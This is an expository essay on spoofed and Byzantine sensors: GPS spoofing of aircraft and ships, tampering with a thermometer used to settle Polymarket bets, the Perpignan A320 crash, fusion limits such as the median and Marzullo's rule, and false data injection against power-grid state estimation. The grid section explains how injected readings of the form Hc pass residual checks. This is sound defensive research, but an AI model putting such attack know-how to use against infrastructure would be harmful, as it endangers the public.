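An aircraft uses GPS for much more than navigation. Its terrain warning system, for example, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground ahead and issues a command to pull up if the aircraft is heading for a mountain. If the position is false, the system uses the wrong part of the map. Crews of spoofed flights have received commands to pull up when no terrain was near. A false position that places the aircraft over flat country could also prevent a warning that the crew needs.

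Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told ABC 17 News he feared that false alarms would desensitise pilots and that they would stop trusting the warnings. Spoofing would then lead crews to give less weight to an honest safety system, much as false satellite readings can lead a car's filter to reject its LiDAR. The FAA's *GPS Interference*, a set of slides for pilots, warns that crews may also be unable to identify or deselect the erroneous signal.

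Counterfeit signals can also change an aircraft's clock, because a satellite receiver works out the time along with its position and many aircraft set their clocks from it. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists time shifts among the signs of interference that the FAA wants crews to recognise. It also lists functions that depend on position and timing data, including the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange and the broadcasts that tell other aircraft where a plane is. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* recommends that before departure pilots set a mechanical watch, which radio signals cannot alter, from a reliable source.

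Damage by the third route, through the aircraft's inertial unit, is the hardest to repair. The unit calculates position from its own measurements of acceleration and rotation, and can do this without any outside signal. Small errors accumulate and the position drifts, so many modern units use GPS to correct it, which makes them less useful as a check on GPS. A false GPS position can introduce an error into the unit's own calculation, and that error can persist after genuine signals return. TechnTrek's *Space Tech* (2026) quotes the FAA's warning of "lingering effects" on both the inertial position and the aircraft's clock.

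An inertial unit that drifts by one nautical mile an hour is about three miles out after three hours without GPS. If it instead accepts a spoofed position 60 miles to the west, it is about 60 miles out, and it disagrees with the genuine GPS position when that returns. A crew that has just learned to distrust GPS might well trust the inertial unit, which is now wrong. OPSGROUP advises pilots to find out before a flight whether their aircraft has a standalone inertial unit or a hybrid one that GPS corrects, as on the Boeing 787. According to OPSGROUP, the GPS receiver can also appear normal after spoofing while still holding false data, so the crew cannot safely assume that the problem ends when the aircraft leaves the affected area.

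ICAO lists interference as a possible contributor to three of the most serious kinds of accident: flying a sound aircraft into the ground, colliding in mid-air and losing control. This is a judgement about risk, not a count of crashes. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2026) stresses that a spoofed aircraft remains fully controllable. Pilots can cross-check against ground beacons and ask controllers for headings, but these checks take attention, often when pilots have little to spare.

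### The King Air crash in New Mexico

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a King Air air ambulance hit a ridge in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The crash has become closely associated with GPS interference, but it involved jamming rather than spoofing, and the cause of the crash is still unknown. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

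The US military was jamming GPS in the area, as an official notice to pilots had announced. About eight minutes after take-off, the pilots reported they had lost GPS. The controller gave them headings to fly instead, and a supervisor asked the military to stop. By 00:07 the aircraft's position broadcasts were back to normal. A minute later the pilots reported they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. The supervisor then told the military it could resume jamming. The night was moonless, and about five minutes later the aircraft descended and hit the ridge.

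The crew lost GPS, but they crashed after choosing an approach on which they were responsible for avoiding the mountains themselves. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, quotes a retired airline pilot who argues that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash, and reports that the final findings are due in 2027. The preliminary report establishes that jamming was under way and disrupted navigation, but it names no factors in the crash. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) goes further, calling this the first report in which the NTSB has found jamming to be a factor.

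The laboratory's Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands range, thinks the air ambulance probably met "cover jamming". Some of the tests use spoofed signals, and the Army put powerful jammers around the perimeter so that those signals would not mislead civilian aircraft. If he is right, the Army had decided that these aircraft were safer with no GPS position than with a false one. That is usually sensible, because a crew that knows it has lost GPS can navigate by other means, but it still takes a useful source away from pilots flying near mountains in the dark.

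### Ships that jump and ships that run aground

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed over a radio system called AIS so that other ships and authorities on shore can track them. The position comes from GPS, so when someone spoofs a ship's GPS signal, both the crew and everyone who relies on the ship's broadcasts get a false position.

In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia*, of about 75,000 tons, ran aground in the Red Sea and was stuck for more than five weeks. Salvage and delay cost millions of dollars. Reports attribute the grounding to spoofing, and a reconstruction of its AIS track shows the ship's false route diverging from its real one. A ship of this size also has radar and a depth sounder, which do not depend on GPS, so a false position can put it aground only if the crew do not use them, or use them too late.

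Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for the same pattern worldwide, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They had no independent record of where the ships really were, so they searched for movements that no ship could make. They used a Kalman filter to forecast each ship's next position and flagged any report that was more than 5 kilometres from the forecast, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an anomalous episode if at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports in half an hour were flagged.

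A broken transponder can also produce such readings, and so can a crew that falsifies its own broadcasts while its GPS works correctly, which the researchers call self-spoofing. A crew that does this is a self-interested source, since it knows where the ship is and wants to hide this from others. To exclude both causes, the researchers kept only places where many ships gave abnormal readings together. They found 31 persistent areas of abnormal readings, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing, often near conflicts or in waters affected by sanctions. One area, already active in January 2025, was at the place in the Red Sea where *MSC Antonia* later ran aground. A warning based on such data might have reached the ship months in advance.

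The method can detect only crude spoofing. A false position that drifted a few hundred metres from the true one would not exceed the 5-kilometre limit, and an attack on a single ship would look like a faulty transponder. The study therefore shows that wide-area spoofing is common, but it cannot measure the slow, targeted kind that works best against a car's fusion system. Such attacks on ships could be very rare, or they could be going unnoticed.

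The visible effects of GPS interference off California in January 2026 revealed little about intent. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) write that seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS failures late on the evening of the 29th. AIS data showed the positions of at least seven vessels jumping, and one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. Aircraft and fixed reference stations on land recorded anomalies within the same hour. The weather was clear, the largest jumps lasted only minutes, and every affected ship reached port safely.

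Officials in Long Beach identified a GPS test as the likely cause, and Haley and Goward think it was a scheduled test at a nearby military range. They consider the jumps consistent with spoofing but don't rule out other kinds of disruption. Nobody appears to have meant to send the ships off course, but their navigation systems received false positions at night in a busy shipping lane. In worse conditions, the consequences could have been the same as those of an attack.

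### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

A case in France in April 2026 had a much clearer motive. Météo-France, the national weather service, has an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Pilots and controllers use its readings for take-offs and landings. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used the same station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

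On the evening of 6 April the recorded temperature suddenly rose by 4°C. Most traders had expected a high of about 18°C, but one had bet heavily on more than 21°C and made almost €30,000, according to Mealha in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*.

On 15 April, the recorded temperature jumped again. It had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) takes these readings from the station's own data. (Mealha dates the second jump to 19 April, but Polymarket switched to a different station that day, and the weather service's statement to DL News concerned readings on the 6th and 15th.) NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader who had staked $119 against a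 high of 18°C made a profit of $21,398. The odds implied about a 1 in 180 chance of winning.

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among those to report the anomaly, noted that the humidity had plunged at the same time. Warming air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so a heater beside the station would affect both instruments. But a real burst of warm air could also lower the humidity, which made the reading poor evidence either way. The neighbouring stations provided better evidence, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that none of them had recorded a jump.

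Météo-France inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on both the data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Online rumours about a hair dryer or a lighter remain unverified. The police and court officials declined to comment in April, and the complaint is the last documented step in the criminal case. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget airport but did not reverse the earlier payouts.

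*France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July. No official has confirmed a connection with the thermometer. Polymarket has since challenged the block in court, according to *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (24matins, 2026).

If somebody did heat the sensor to win a bet, that person was a self-interested source unusually similar to a malicious one. Betting against the market pays best when the market is most confident, so the tamperer's profit grows with the other traders' error, much as a malicious expert's gain does. Unlike a malicious expert, who cannot change the outcome it lies about, the tamperer changed the recorded outcome. Traders who had correctly forecast a high of 18°C lost money, and a rule that weighted traders by track record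 would have lowered their weights for that forecast.

The tamperer presumably didn't mean to endanger aircraft, but Hallali warned that false readings at an airport could do so. Hallali was watching the station because his company certifies insurance policies whose payouts depend on the station's readings. The more decisions depend on one instrument, the more people have a reason to tamper with it, and the tampering may harm people who have nothing to do with the bet.

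Polymarket's settlement rule used a single sensor, although several were available. Suppose it had used the median, or middle value, of three stations whose true highs were 18.2, 18.5 and 18.8°C. Raising the third reading to 21.9°C would have left the median at 18.5°C. To change the result, someone would have had to heat two thermometers at different sites on the same evening. Naming a single station does prevent disputes over which reading counts, and stations around a city differ by a degree or so on an ordinary day. But after the switch to Le Bourget, settlement still depended on one thermometer.

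### Two frozen sensors that agreed

Having several sensors helps only if most of them are right. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on flight 888T, a test flight before XL Airways Germany returned the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. It had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A320's computers normally prevent a stall by limiting the angle, which requires measuring it.

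Technicians had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without properly protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that the BEA, the French accident investigator, found that this water froze at altitude. According to the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck until the end of the flight. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, which draws on the full BEA report, gives their readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for cruising, and the crew did not notice that the sensors were stuck.

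About an hour into the flight, the pilots slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection. The angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors kept showing about 4 degrees. The protection did not operate, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The usual account is that the computers discarded the reading from the third sensor, which was working, because it differed from the other two. The BEA's synopsis does not describe that step, but any system that uses the two closest of three readings would have done the same.

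The sensors were not the only cause. The BEA also criticised the crew's improvised procedures. In its summary of the final report, the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the pilots did the low-speed check at a relatively low altitude and had little training in such flights. Doing the check at a higher altitude would have given them more room to recover.

The failure had features one might expect of an attack, although no attacker was involved. Two sensors gave matching, plausible but false readings during the one manoeuvre for which the readings were vital. They agreed because the same rinse had wetted both sensors and both froze during the same cruise. Designers often treat such a combination as almost impossible. If each of the three sensors failed independently on one flight in 10,000, the chance that two would fail on the same flight would be about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million,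 but these failures shared a cause.

A shared cause can therefore defeat redundancy without any malice. But an attacker can create the shared cause deliberately, choose when to do it, and repeat it if it works. Icing is no more likely on evenings when a large bet is open. At Charles de Gaulle, an ordinary fault is hard to believe because the recorded temperature jumped twice in nine days, each time to the benefit of someone who had bet on an unlikely result.

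The remedies also differ. Once the BEA had traced the ice to the rinse, maintenance crews could prevent a repetition by covering the sensors. Unlike water, a person who wants to win a bet can adapt to a remedy by studying the new arrangement and travelling to Le Bourget.

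## How many lying sensors a network can tolerate

On the A320 that crashed off Perpignan, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors agreed on a false value. A rule that compares only the current readings of three sensors cannot recover from this, because the readings would look the same if those two were right and the third were wrong. Mathematicians have worked out, for several kinds of network, how many false sensors create this ambiguity. The limit is often half the sensors, but it can be far lower when only a few measure the same thing. Researchers call a sensor that may report anything "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

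### Direct readings and the median

Suppose five thermometers measure the same room, which is at 20°C, and an attacker makes two of them read 35°C. The readings are 20, 20, 20, 35 and 35. The median is 20 whatever the two false thermometers report, but the average rises to 26, and higher false readings would raise it further. With four thermometers and two false ones, the readings are 20, 20, 35 and 35, and either pair could be the false one. So if p sensors measure a quantity directly and without error, and an attacker may control any q of them, the true value can be recovered only if q is less than p/2.

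Real sensors are noisy, so honest readings do not match exactly and a small lie can pass for noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) illustrates this difficulty with three noisy sensors, one of them attacked, and shows how to find two that are reliable enough to use. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives a simple rule for N sensors that measure the same distance, when up to q of them may be attacked. The rule is to average the readings of every group of N − q sensors and choose the group whose readings are closest to their average. If N is greater than 2q, every such group contains at least one honest sensor, which limits how far a tightly clustered group can be from the true distance.

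For example, suppose a car is 20 metres away, two honest sensors read 19.8 and 20.1, and a third gives a false reading. If the false reading is 25, the two honest readings are the closest pair, and the estimate is their average, 19.95. If the false reading is 20.2, the closest pair is 20.1 and 20.2, and the estimate is 20.15. The attacker has changed the estimate, but it is off by only 0.15 metres, less than the first honest sensor's error of 0.2 metres.

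Detecting an attack takes fewer honest sensors than correcting it. If all the thermometers in a room agree and at least one is honest, the shared reading must be right. Five thermometers are therefore enough to detect up to four false readings, but they are enough to identify the true temperature only if at most two readings are false. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on the general form of the condition for detection, which is that the remaining sensors must still determine the system's state after any k sensors are removed. Its method detects attacks on up to k sensors while the readings stay encrypted.

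### Yes-or-no reports

Many networks save power and bandwidth by having each sensor send a single bit, 1 for "danger" or 0 for "safe". A fusion centre then combines the bits into one decision, for instance by declaring danger if enough sensors send a 1.

Let p be the probability that an honest sensor sends a 1. It might be 0.9 when there is danger and 0.1 when there is none. If a share α of the sensors flip their reports, the probability that a randomly chosen report is a 1 becomes

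(1 − α)p + α(1 − p)

With α = 0.4, this is 0.58 when there is danger and 0.42 when there is none. Among 100 sensors, the expected number of ones is 58 with danger and 42 without. The count typically varies by only about 3, so the centre would rarely make a mistake. With ten sensors the expected numbers are 5.8 and 4.2, and mistakes would be common. At α = 1/2 the formula gives 1/2 for every p, so the reports contain no information about the danger, however many sensors there are.

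*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that half is the smallest share of liars that can "blind" the centre in this way. The proof assumes that all the sensors are equally accurate, that their errors are independent given the truth, and that the liars have only their own fallible observations to flip. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Rawat, Anand and colleagues, 2011) studies liars among radios that jointly check whether a licensed frequency is free. A self-interested radio could report a free frequency as busy to keep others off it.

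Earlier work by Marano, Matta and Tong (2009) considered liars who know the truth, as the malicious expert does. Such liars need a smaller share. If they always send the wrong answer, the centre receives a 1 with probability (1 − α)p₁ when there is danger and (1 − α)p₀ + α when there is none, where p₁ and p₀ are the honest sensors' probabilities in the two cases. The two are equal when

α = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + p₁ − p₀)

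For honest sensors that are right 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent, and for sensors that are right 60 per cent of the time, it is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. The limit of half therefore assumes that the attacker is as poorly informed as the sensors. Weak sensors offer much less protection against a better-informed attacker.

Flipping every report is not always the liars' best strategy. If the centre knows that 80 per cent of its sensors always flip, it can reverse the majority's verdict and do well. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) finds cases in which liars do better by making their reports as uninformative as possible. But if liars flip only some of the time, it takes more of them to make the reports useless to the centre. According to *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with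 Byzantine Data* (2014), the share of liars needed is 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁), where P₁₀ and P₀₁ are the probabilities that a liar flips a 0 and a 1. If both are 0.8, the share is 62.5 per cent.

More detailed reports can raise the limit. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) finds a large improvement when sensors choose among M values instead of two. If each liar replaces its true value with one of the others at random, the reports become uninformative when the fraction of liars, α, satisfies 1 − α = α/(M − 1), so α = (M − 1)/M. With four values, three-quarters of the sensors would have to lie. But this depends on the attacker not knowing what the values mean. If the values run from "surely safe" to "surely dangerous" and honest reports are symmetrical, liars can send the mirror image of what they observe, and only half the sensors have to lie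 to make the reports uninformative.

A centre that collects reports for longer can also look for sensors that behave unusually. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) restates the limit of half and describes ways to isolate sensors whose reports deviate from the pattern expected of honest ones. Vempaty, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Adaptive Learning of Byzantines' Behavior in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* that a centre can use data collected over time to identify the lying sensors, whatever their share. The limit of half thus applies to a centre that has no record of the sensors' past behaviour.

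### Sensors that report a range

Some sensors report a range that should contain the true value. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, showed how to combine n such intervals when at most f of them are wrong. The true value must lie in at least n − f intervals, so his rule returns the range from the lowest to the highest point that at least n − f intervals cover.

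If three sensors report the intervals [9, 11], [10, 12] and [11.5, 14], and at most one is lying (f = 1), at least two of the intervals must contain the true value. The first and second overlap on [10, 11], and the second and third on [11.5, 12]. The result is [10, 12], the smallest interval that contains both overlaps.

Without the third sensor, and with both others trusted, the result would have been [10, 11]. The third sensor doubles the width of that interval and moves its midpoint from 10.5 to 11. Marzullo's test for faulty sensors does not exclude the third sensor, because it rejects only intervals that lie wholly outside the result, and [11.5, 14] overlaps the result. This caution is reasonable, because the third sensor is wrong if the true value is 10.5, but the first is wrong if the true value is 11.7. If the third sensor had reported [12.5, 15], it would have overlapped neither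 of the others, and the rule would have returned [10, 11] and identified the third sensor as faulty. A moderate lie therefore has more effect than a large one, as with the residual test in a single vehicle.

If fewer than half the sensors are faulty and none can report an excessively wide interval, the result is no wider than the widest input. If faulty sensors can report intervals of any width, fewer than a third of the sensors can be faulty for a stronger guarantee, that the result is no wider than some working sensor's interval. For example, if the third sensor reports [0, 100], the result becomes [9, 12], which is wider than either honest interval. A fourth sensor that reads [9.5, 11.5] would narrow the result to [9.5, 11.5], because three intervals must now overlap. When half or more of the sensors may be faulty, attackers can make the result as wide as they like.

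These guarantees hold only if f is set correctly. If two of the three sensors falsely report [20, 22], a rule with f = 1 returns [20, 22] and excludes the honest sensor. Marzullo designed for breakdowns and assumed that sensors fail independently, but an attacker can violate that assumption.

Simulations in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) are consistent with the guarantee for one-third: Marzullo's rule performed well with ten sensors as long as no more than a third were faulty. *CRSF* (2026) ran Marzullo-style rules on up to 261 simulated sensors, in a system that keeps each reading private and tolerates collusion between sensors and servers. But the faulty sensors in its timing tests sent nothing, so those tests measure running time and provide no new evidence of how well the rules withstand false readings.

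### When sensors measure different things

The limit of half assumes that every sensor measures the same quantity. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extends it to systems that change over time and whose sensors measure different things. The state x is a list of numbers, such as a car's position and speed. A matrix A turns the state at one moment into the state at the next, and a matrix C turns the state into sensor readings. An attacker can add anything to the readings of up to q sensors, but must attack the same sensors throughout.

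The starting state is recoverable from T rounds of readings exactly when

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp is the set of sensors whose readings would differ between them. The condition requires any two starting states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

To see why, suppose two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If the first state is true, an attacker who controls q of these sensors can make them read as they would in the second. If the second is true, an attacker who controls the other q can make those read as they would in the first. The operator receives identical readings in both cases, so no calculation can tell which state is true. Two states can differ on at most all p sensors in the system, so q must be less than p/2 for the operator to recover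 the true state.

The limit is much lower for a car with three position sensors and ten speedometers, which can tolerate only one false sensor of its thirteen. Two cars that start 10 metres apart at the same speed produce different readings only on the position sensors, so the speedometers cannot help determine where the car started. The number of position sensors, three, must therefore be greater than 2q, which limits q to one. The position sensors do help determine speed, because two cars at different speeds are soon in different places.

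Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" systems reach the highest possible limit, just under half. "Almost all" means that if someone chose the numbers in A and C at random, the chance of a lower limit would be zero. Real systems can easily be among the exceptions because engineers do not choose these numbers at random. For example, a speedometer has an exact zero in C where position would appear.

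Finding a system's limit is also hard, because the straightforward method may have to check every subset of its sensors, and 100 sensors have about 10³⁰ subsets. To recover the state itself, Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies between the readings and the estimate. When every sensor measures the quantity directly, the estimate is the median of the readings. In other systems, the method may correct fewer attacks than the theoretical limit allows.

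A safety system that relies on such recovery can fail suddenly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies monitors that supervise learned control software in mobile phone networks. Recovering the state despite q false sensors requires that the remaining sensors still determine it after any 2q are removed, which is equivalent to the condition above. The paper finds that a monitor's guarantee, which either holds or does not, fails abruptly as an attack grows, although the estimate may worsen gradually.

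Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, says that a system can sometimes recover its state when more than half its sensors are false, which seems to break the limit. The method calculates a candidate state from each set of sensors that might be honest and looks for a value that appears repeatedly. In one example, an attacker corrupts four of six sensors. Two of the six candidates match, the other four are all different, and the matching value is correct.

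The method succeeds there because the four false sensors receive unrelated errors, including large constants and waves. Six thermometers reading 20, 20, 31, 47, 12 and 66 would likewise suggest 20. If the four false ones all read 31, the method would choose 31. This kind of coordinated lie is the exception in Liu's theorems, and he argues that it is very hard to produce because the attacker must know the system in detail. That difficulty may protect against a clumsy attacker, but the limit of half still applies to any guarantee against every attacker.

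### False readings that a power grid accepts

Power grids show how few sensors an attacker may need. A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about the grid, so it estimates the grid's state from many meters. In the simplified "DC" model, the unknowns are voltage angles at points in the grid, and the power on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its ends. The readings are

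z = Hx + e

where x lists the angles, e the meter errors, and H describes how each meter responds to each angle. The centre chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and calculates the residual z − Hx̂. A large residual indicates bad data.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, which expands a 2009 conference paper, found a way around this test. If an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the best estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

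z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. The false readings describe a different state of the grid just as consistently as the originals described the true one.

In a grid with three points and a line between each pair, for example, one point serves as the reference, with angle zero, leaving two unknown angles, x₁ and x₂. In suitable units, three equally precise meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The attacker wants to raise x₂ by 2, so c = (0, 2) and a = (0, 2, −2).

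| | Readings | Estimated angles | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5, 3, 2.3 | 5.1, 2.9 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| After the attack | 5, 5, 0.3 | 5.1, 4.9 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The estimated flow on the third line falls from 2.2 to 0.2, but the test does not detect the change. If the attacker had changed only the second meter, the residual would have been almost eight times as large. The centre would have detected an error, but with only three meters it could not have identified which one was false.

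In a simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that ten meters, less than 1 per cent of the total, were usually enough to set one chosen angle to a false value. An angle directly affects only the meters around it, so the other readings remain consistent with the false value. The argument by Fawzi and colleagues implies that if two states of the grid differ on only ten meters, an attacker who controls five of them can prevent the centre from telling which state is true.

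An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise needs many more of them. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), m − n + 1 compromised meters always suffice, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. The attacker must choose the n numbers in c so that the reading of every untouched meter stays the same, which is always possible when fewer than n meters are untouched. For the 300-point grid, with 299 unknown angles, m − n + 1 is 824.

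### How practical the grid attack is

Liu and colleagues themselves stress that the attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in well-guarded control centres. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of them in protected substations, or alter the data in transit. Experienced operators may also notice something odd.

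Later research weakened the first obstacle. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) notes that an attacker can infer the grid model from past operating data. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a detector for such attacks that uses the grid's loops. In the three-point grid, the first reading should equal the sum of the other two. An operator knows such relations from the layout, while an attacker who learns them from noisy data may get them slightly wrong.

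The DC model only approximates the nonlinear "AC" equations that real grids follow. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) explains that this nonlinearity helps operators detect the attack, unless the attacker knows the estimated state. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) designed an undetectable attack on AC estimation and showed in simulation that it could overload power lines.

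However, a false estimate does not necessarily cause damage. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) simulated a fuller set of control-centre software, including the part that keeps spare capacity in case a line or generator fails. The spare capacity absorbed much of the effect, and the attacks described in earlier papers did not easily overload lines in normal operation. Even a more sophisticated attack caused overloads only after another component had failed. An immediate blackout is therefore less likely, though an attacker might wait for a failure or cause one.

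One defence is to secure some of the meters. In the three-point grid, protecting the first two is enough, because any nonzero c would change at least one of them. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the cheapest set of meters that protects chosen parts of the grid. Protecting every angle takes at least as many secure meters as there are unknowns, so the 300-point grid needs at least 299.

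Operators can also use "moving target defence", which adjusts the electrical properties of power lines so that an attack built on the old H leaves a residual. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019) proved in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* that this can stop all such attacks only if the grid has at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. The three-point grid has three lines and two unknowns, so the defence cannot stop every such attack there. A point connected by a single line is never safe, because it lies on no loop and nothing else in the grid cross-checks its angle. An attacker may also eventually learn the new settings, so the 2026 work on adaptive attackers varies the changes.

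### When one attacker reaches most of the sensors

All these limits exist because an attacker who alters some reports can make two different true states produce the same set of reports. The number of sensors that would have to lie to create this ambiguity matters more than the details of the fusion rule. The theorems cover what happens if an attacker controls q sensors, but not how hard it is to control q + 1.

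Corrupting an extra sensor may take no extra effort if many sensors share a weak point. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could hack the computers that store meter readings instead of visiting the meters. If six of nine thermometers send their data through one gateway, anyone who takes over the gateway controls two-thirds of the readings, and therefore the median. It would be safer to treat the six as a single source, which would leave four sources in all. If one of the four were false, their median would still lie within the range of the honest readings. The drawback is less precision when all six are honest, because counting them separately helps average out their errors.

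Spreading the calculation across the network does not remove the problem. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) studies sensors that each keep their own estimate and exchange it with their neighbours. An attacker who controls all the channels between the sensors can make a sensor's error grow without limit and without raising an alarm, but only if that sensor cannot measure the whole state itself. A sensor that measures only its speed, for example, has to rely on its neighbours for its position. The paper's defence is to encode the data on some of the channels.

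Even a little information outside the attacker's control helps against such an attacker. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) shows that with occasional authenticated readings, either the error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable, even if the attacker knows when the readings will arrive. If a false position can drift by one metre a second without raising an alarm, an authenticated reading every ten seconds keeps the error to roughly ten metres. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who can corrupt every sensor reading and every command. The operator must then shut the attacker out for certain periods, and their method calculates how long these periods must be to keep the system safe with a given probability.

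Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, use secure sensors more actively, to expose attacks on several other sensors at once. Their system makes small changes to a drone's control commands, chosen to separate the readings an attack would produce from those the secure sensors allow. Once the two sets of possible readings no longer overlap, the system can detect the attack. The method worked in simulations with false satellite and LiDAR data, but it needs some sensors that the attacker cannot reach.

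## What a malicious expert can do to a forecaster that learns

When half the sensors in a network send false readings, a fusion centre that has only one batch cannot tell which half is correct. A forecaster that learns the true outcome after every round can shift weight towards the expert that turns out to be right, even if it has only two experts and they keep contradicting each other. The malicious-expert model measures how much a dishonest expert can still harm such a forecaster by choosing when to lie.

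### The rules of the game

The standard model has one malicious expert and one honest expert with accuracy μ. The malicious expert knows each outcome in advance, the forecaster's rule and the whole history, but not the honest expert's upcoming prediction. Each expert reports 0 or 1, and the forecaster uses multiplicative weights with a fixed penalty factor ε and suffers absolute loss. Let ρ be the malicious expert's weight and 1 − ρ the honest expert's. Each expert can be right or wrong, so a round can go in four ways.

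| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Forecaster's loss | Malicious expert's next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | ρ | Falls to g(ρ) |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | Stays at ρ |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | Stays at ρ |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − ρ | Rises to g⁻¹(ρ) |

The weights change according to

g(ρ) = ρε / (ρε + 1 − ρ)

g⁻¹(ρ) = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)ε)

These two changes undo each other. A lie that reduces the malicious expert's share of the weight multiplies the ratio of its weight to the other expert's by ε, and a truth that increases its share divides that ratio by ε. With ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, ρ can therefore only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on going down, or 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on going up.

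The malicious expert has to choose before it knows whether the honest expert will be right. The forecaster's expected loss is 1 − μ + μρ if the malicious expert lies and (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) if it tells the truth, a difference of ρ. The malicious expert should therefore lie in the last round, since it has no further use for its weight. In earlier rounds it has to compare the immediate gain of ρ with the weight it will probably lose.

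The examples below use μ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights. In the first round, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.55 if the malicious expert lies and 0.05 if it tells the truth.

### Lying in every round

A constant liar loses weight every time the honest expert is right. In those rounds the forecaster's loss equals the liar's current weight, so the losses run 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, and never total more than about 1.26. When the honest expert is wrong, both experts are wrong and the forecaster loses 1, the same as it would have lost by following the honest expert alone.

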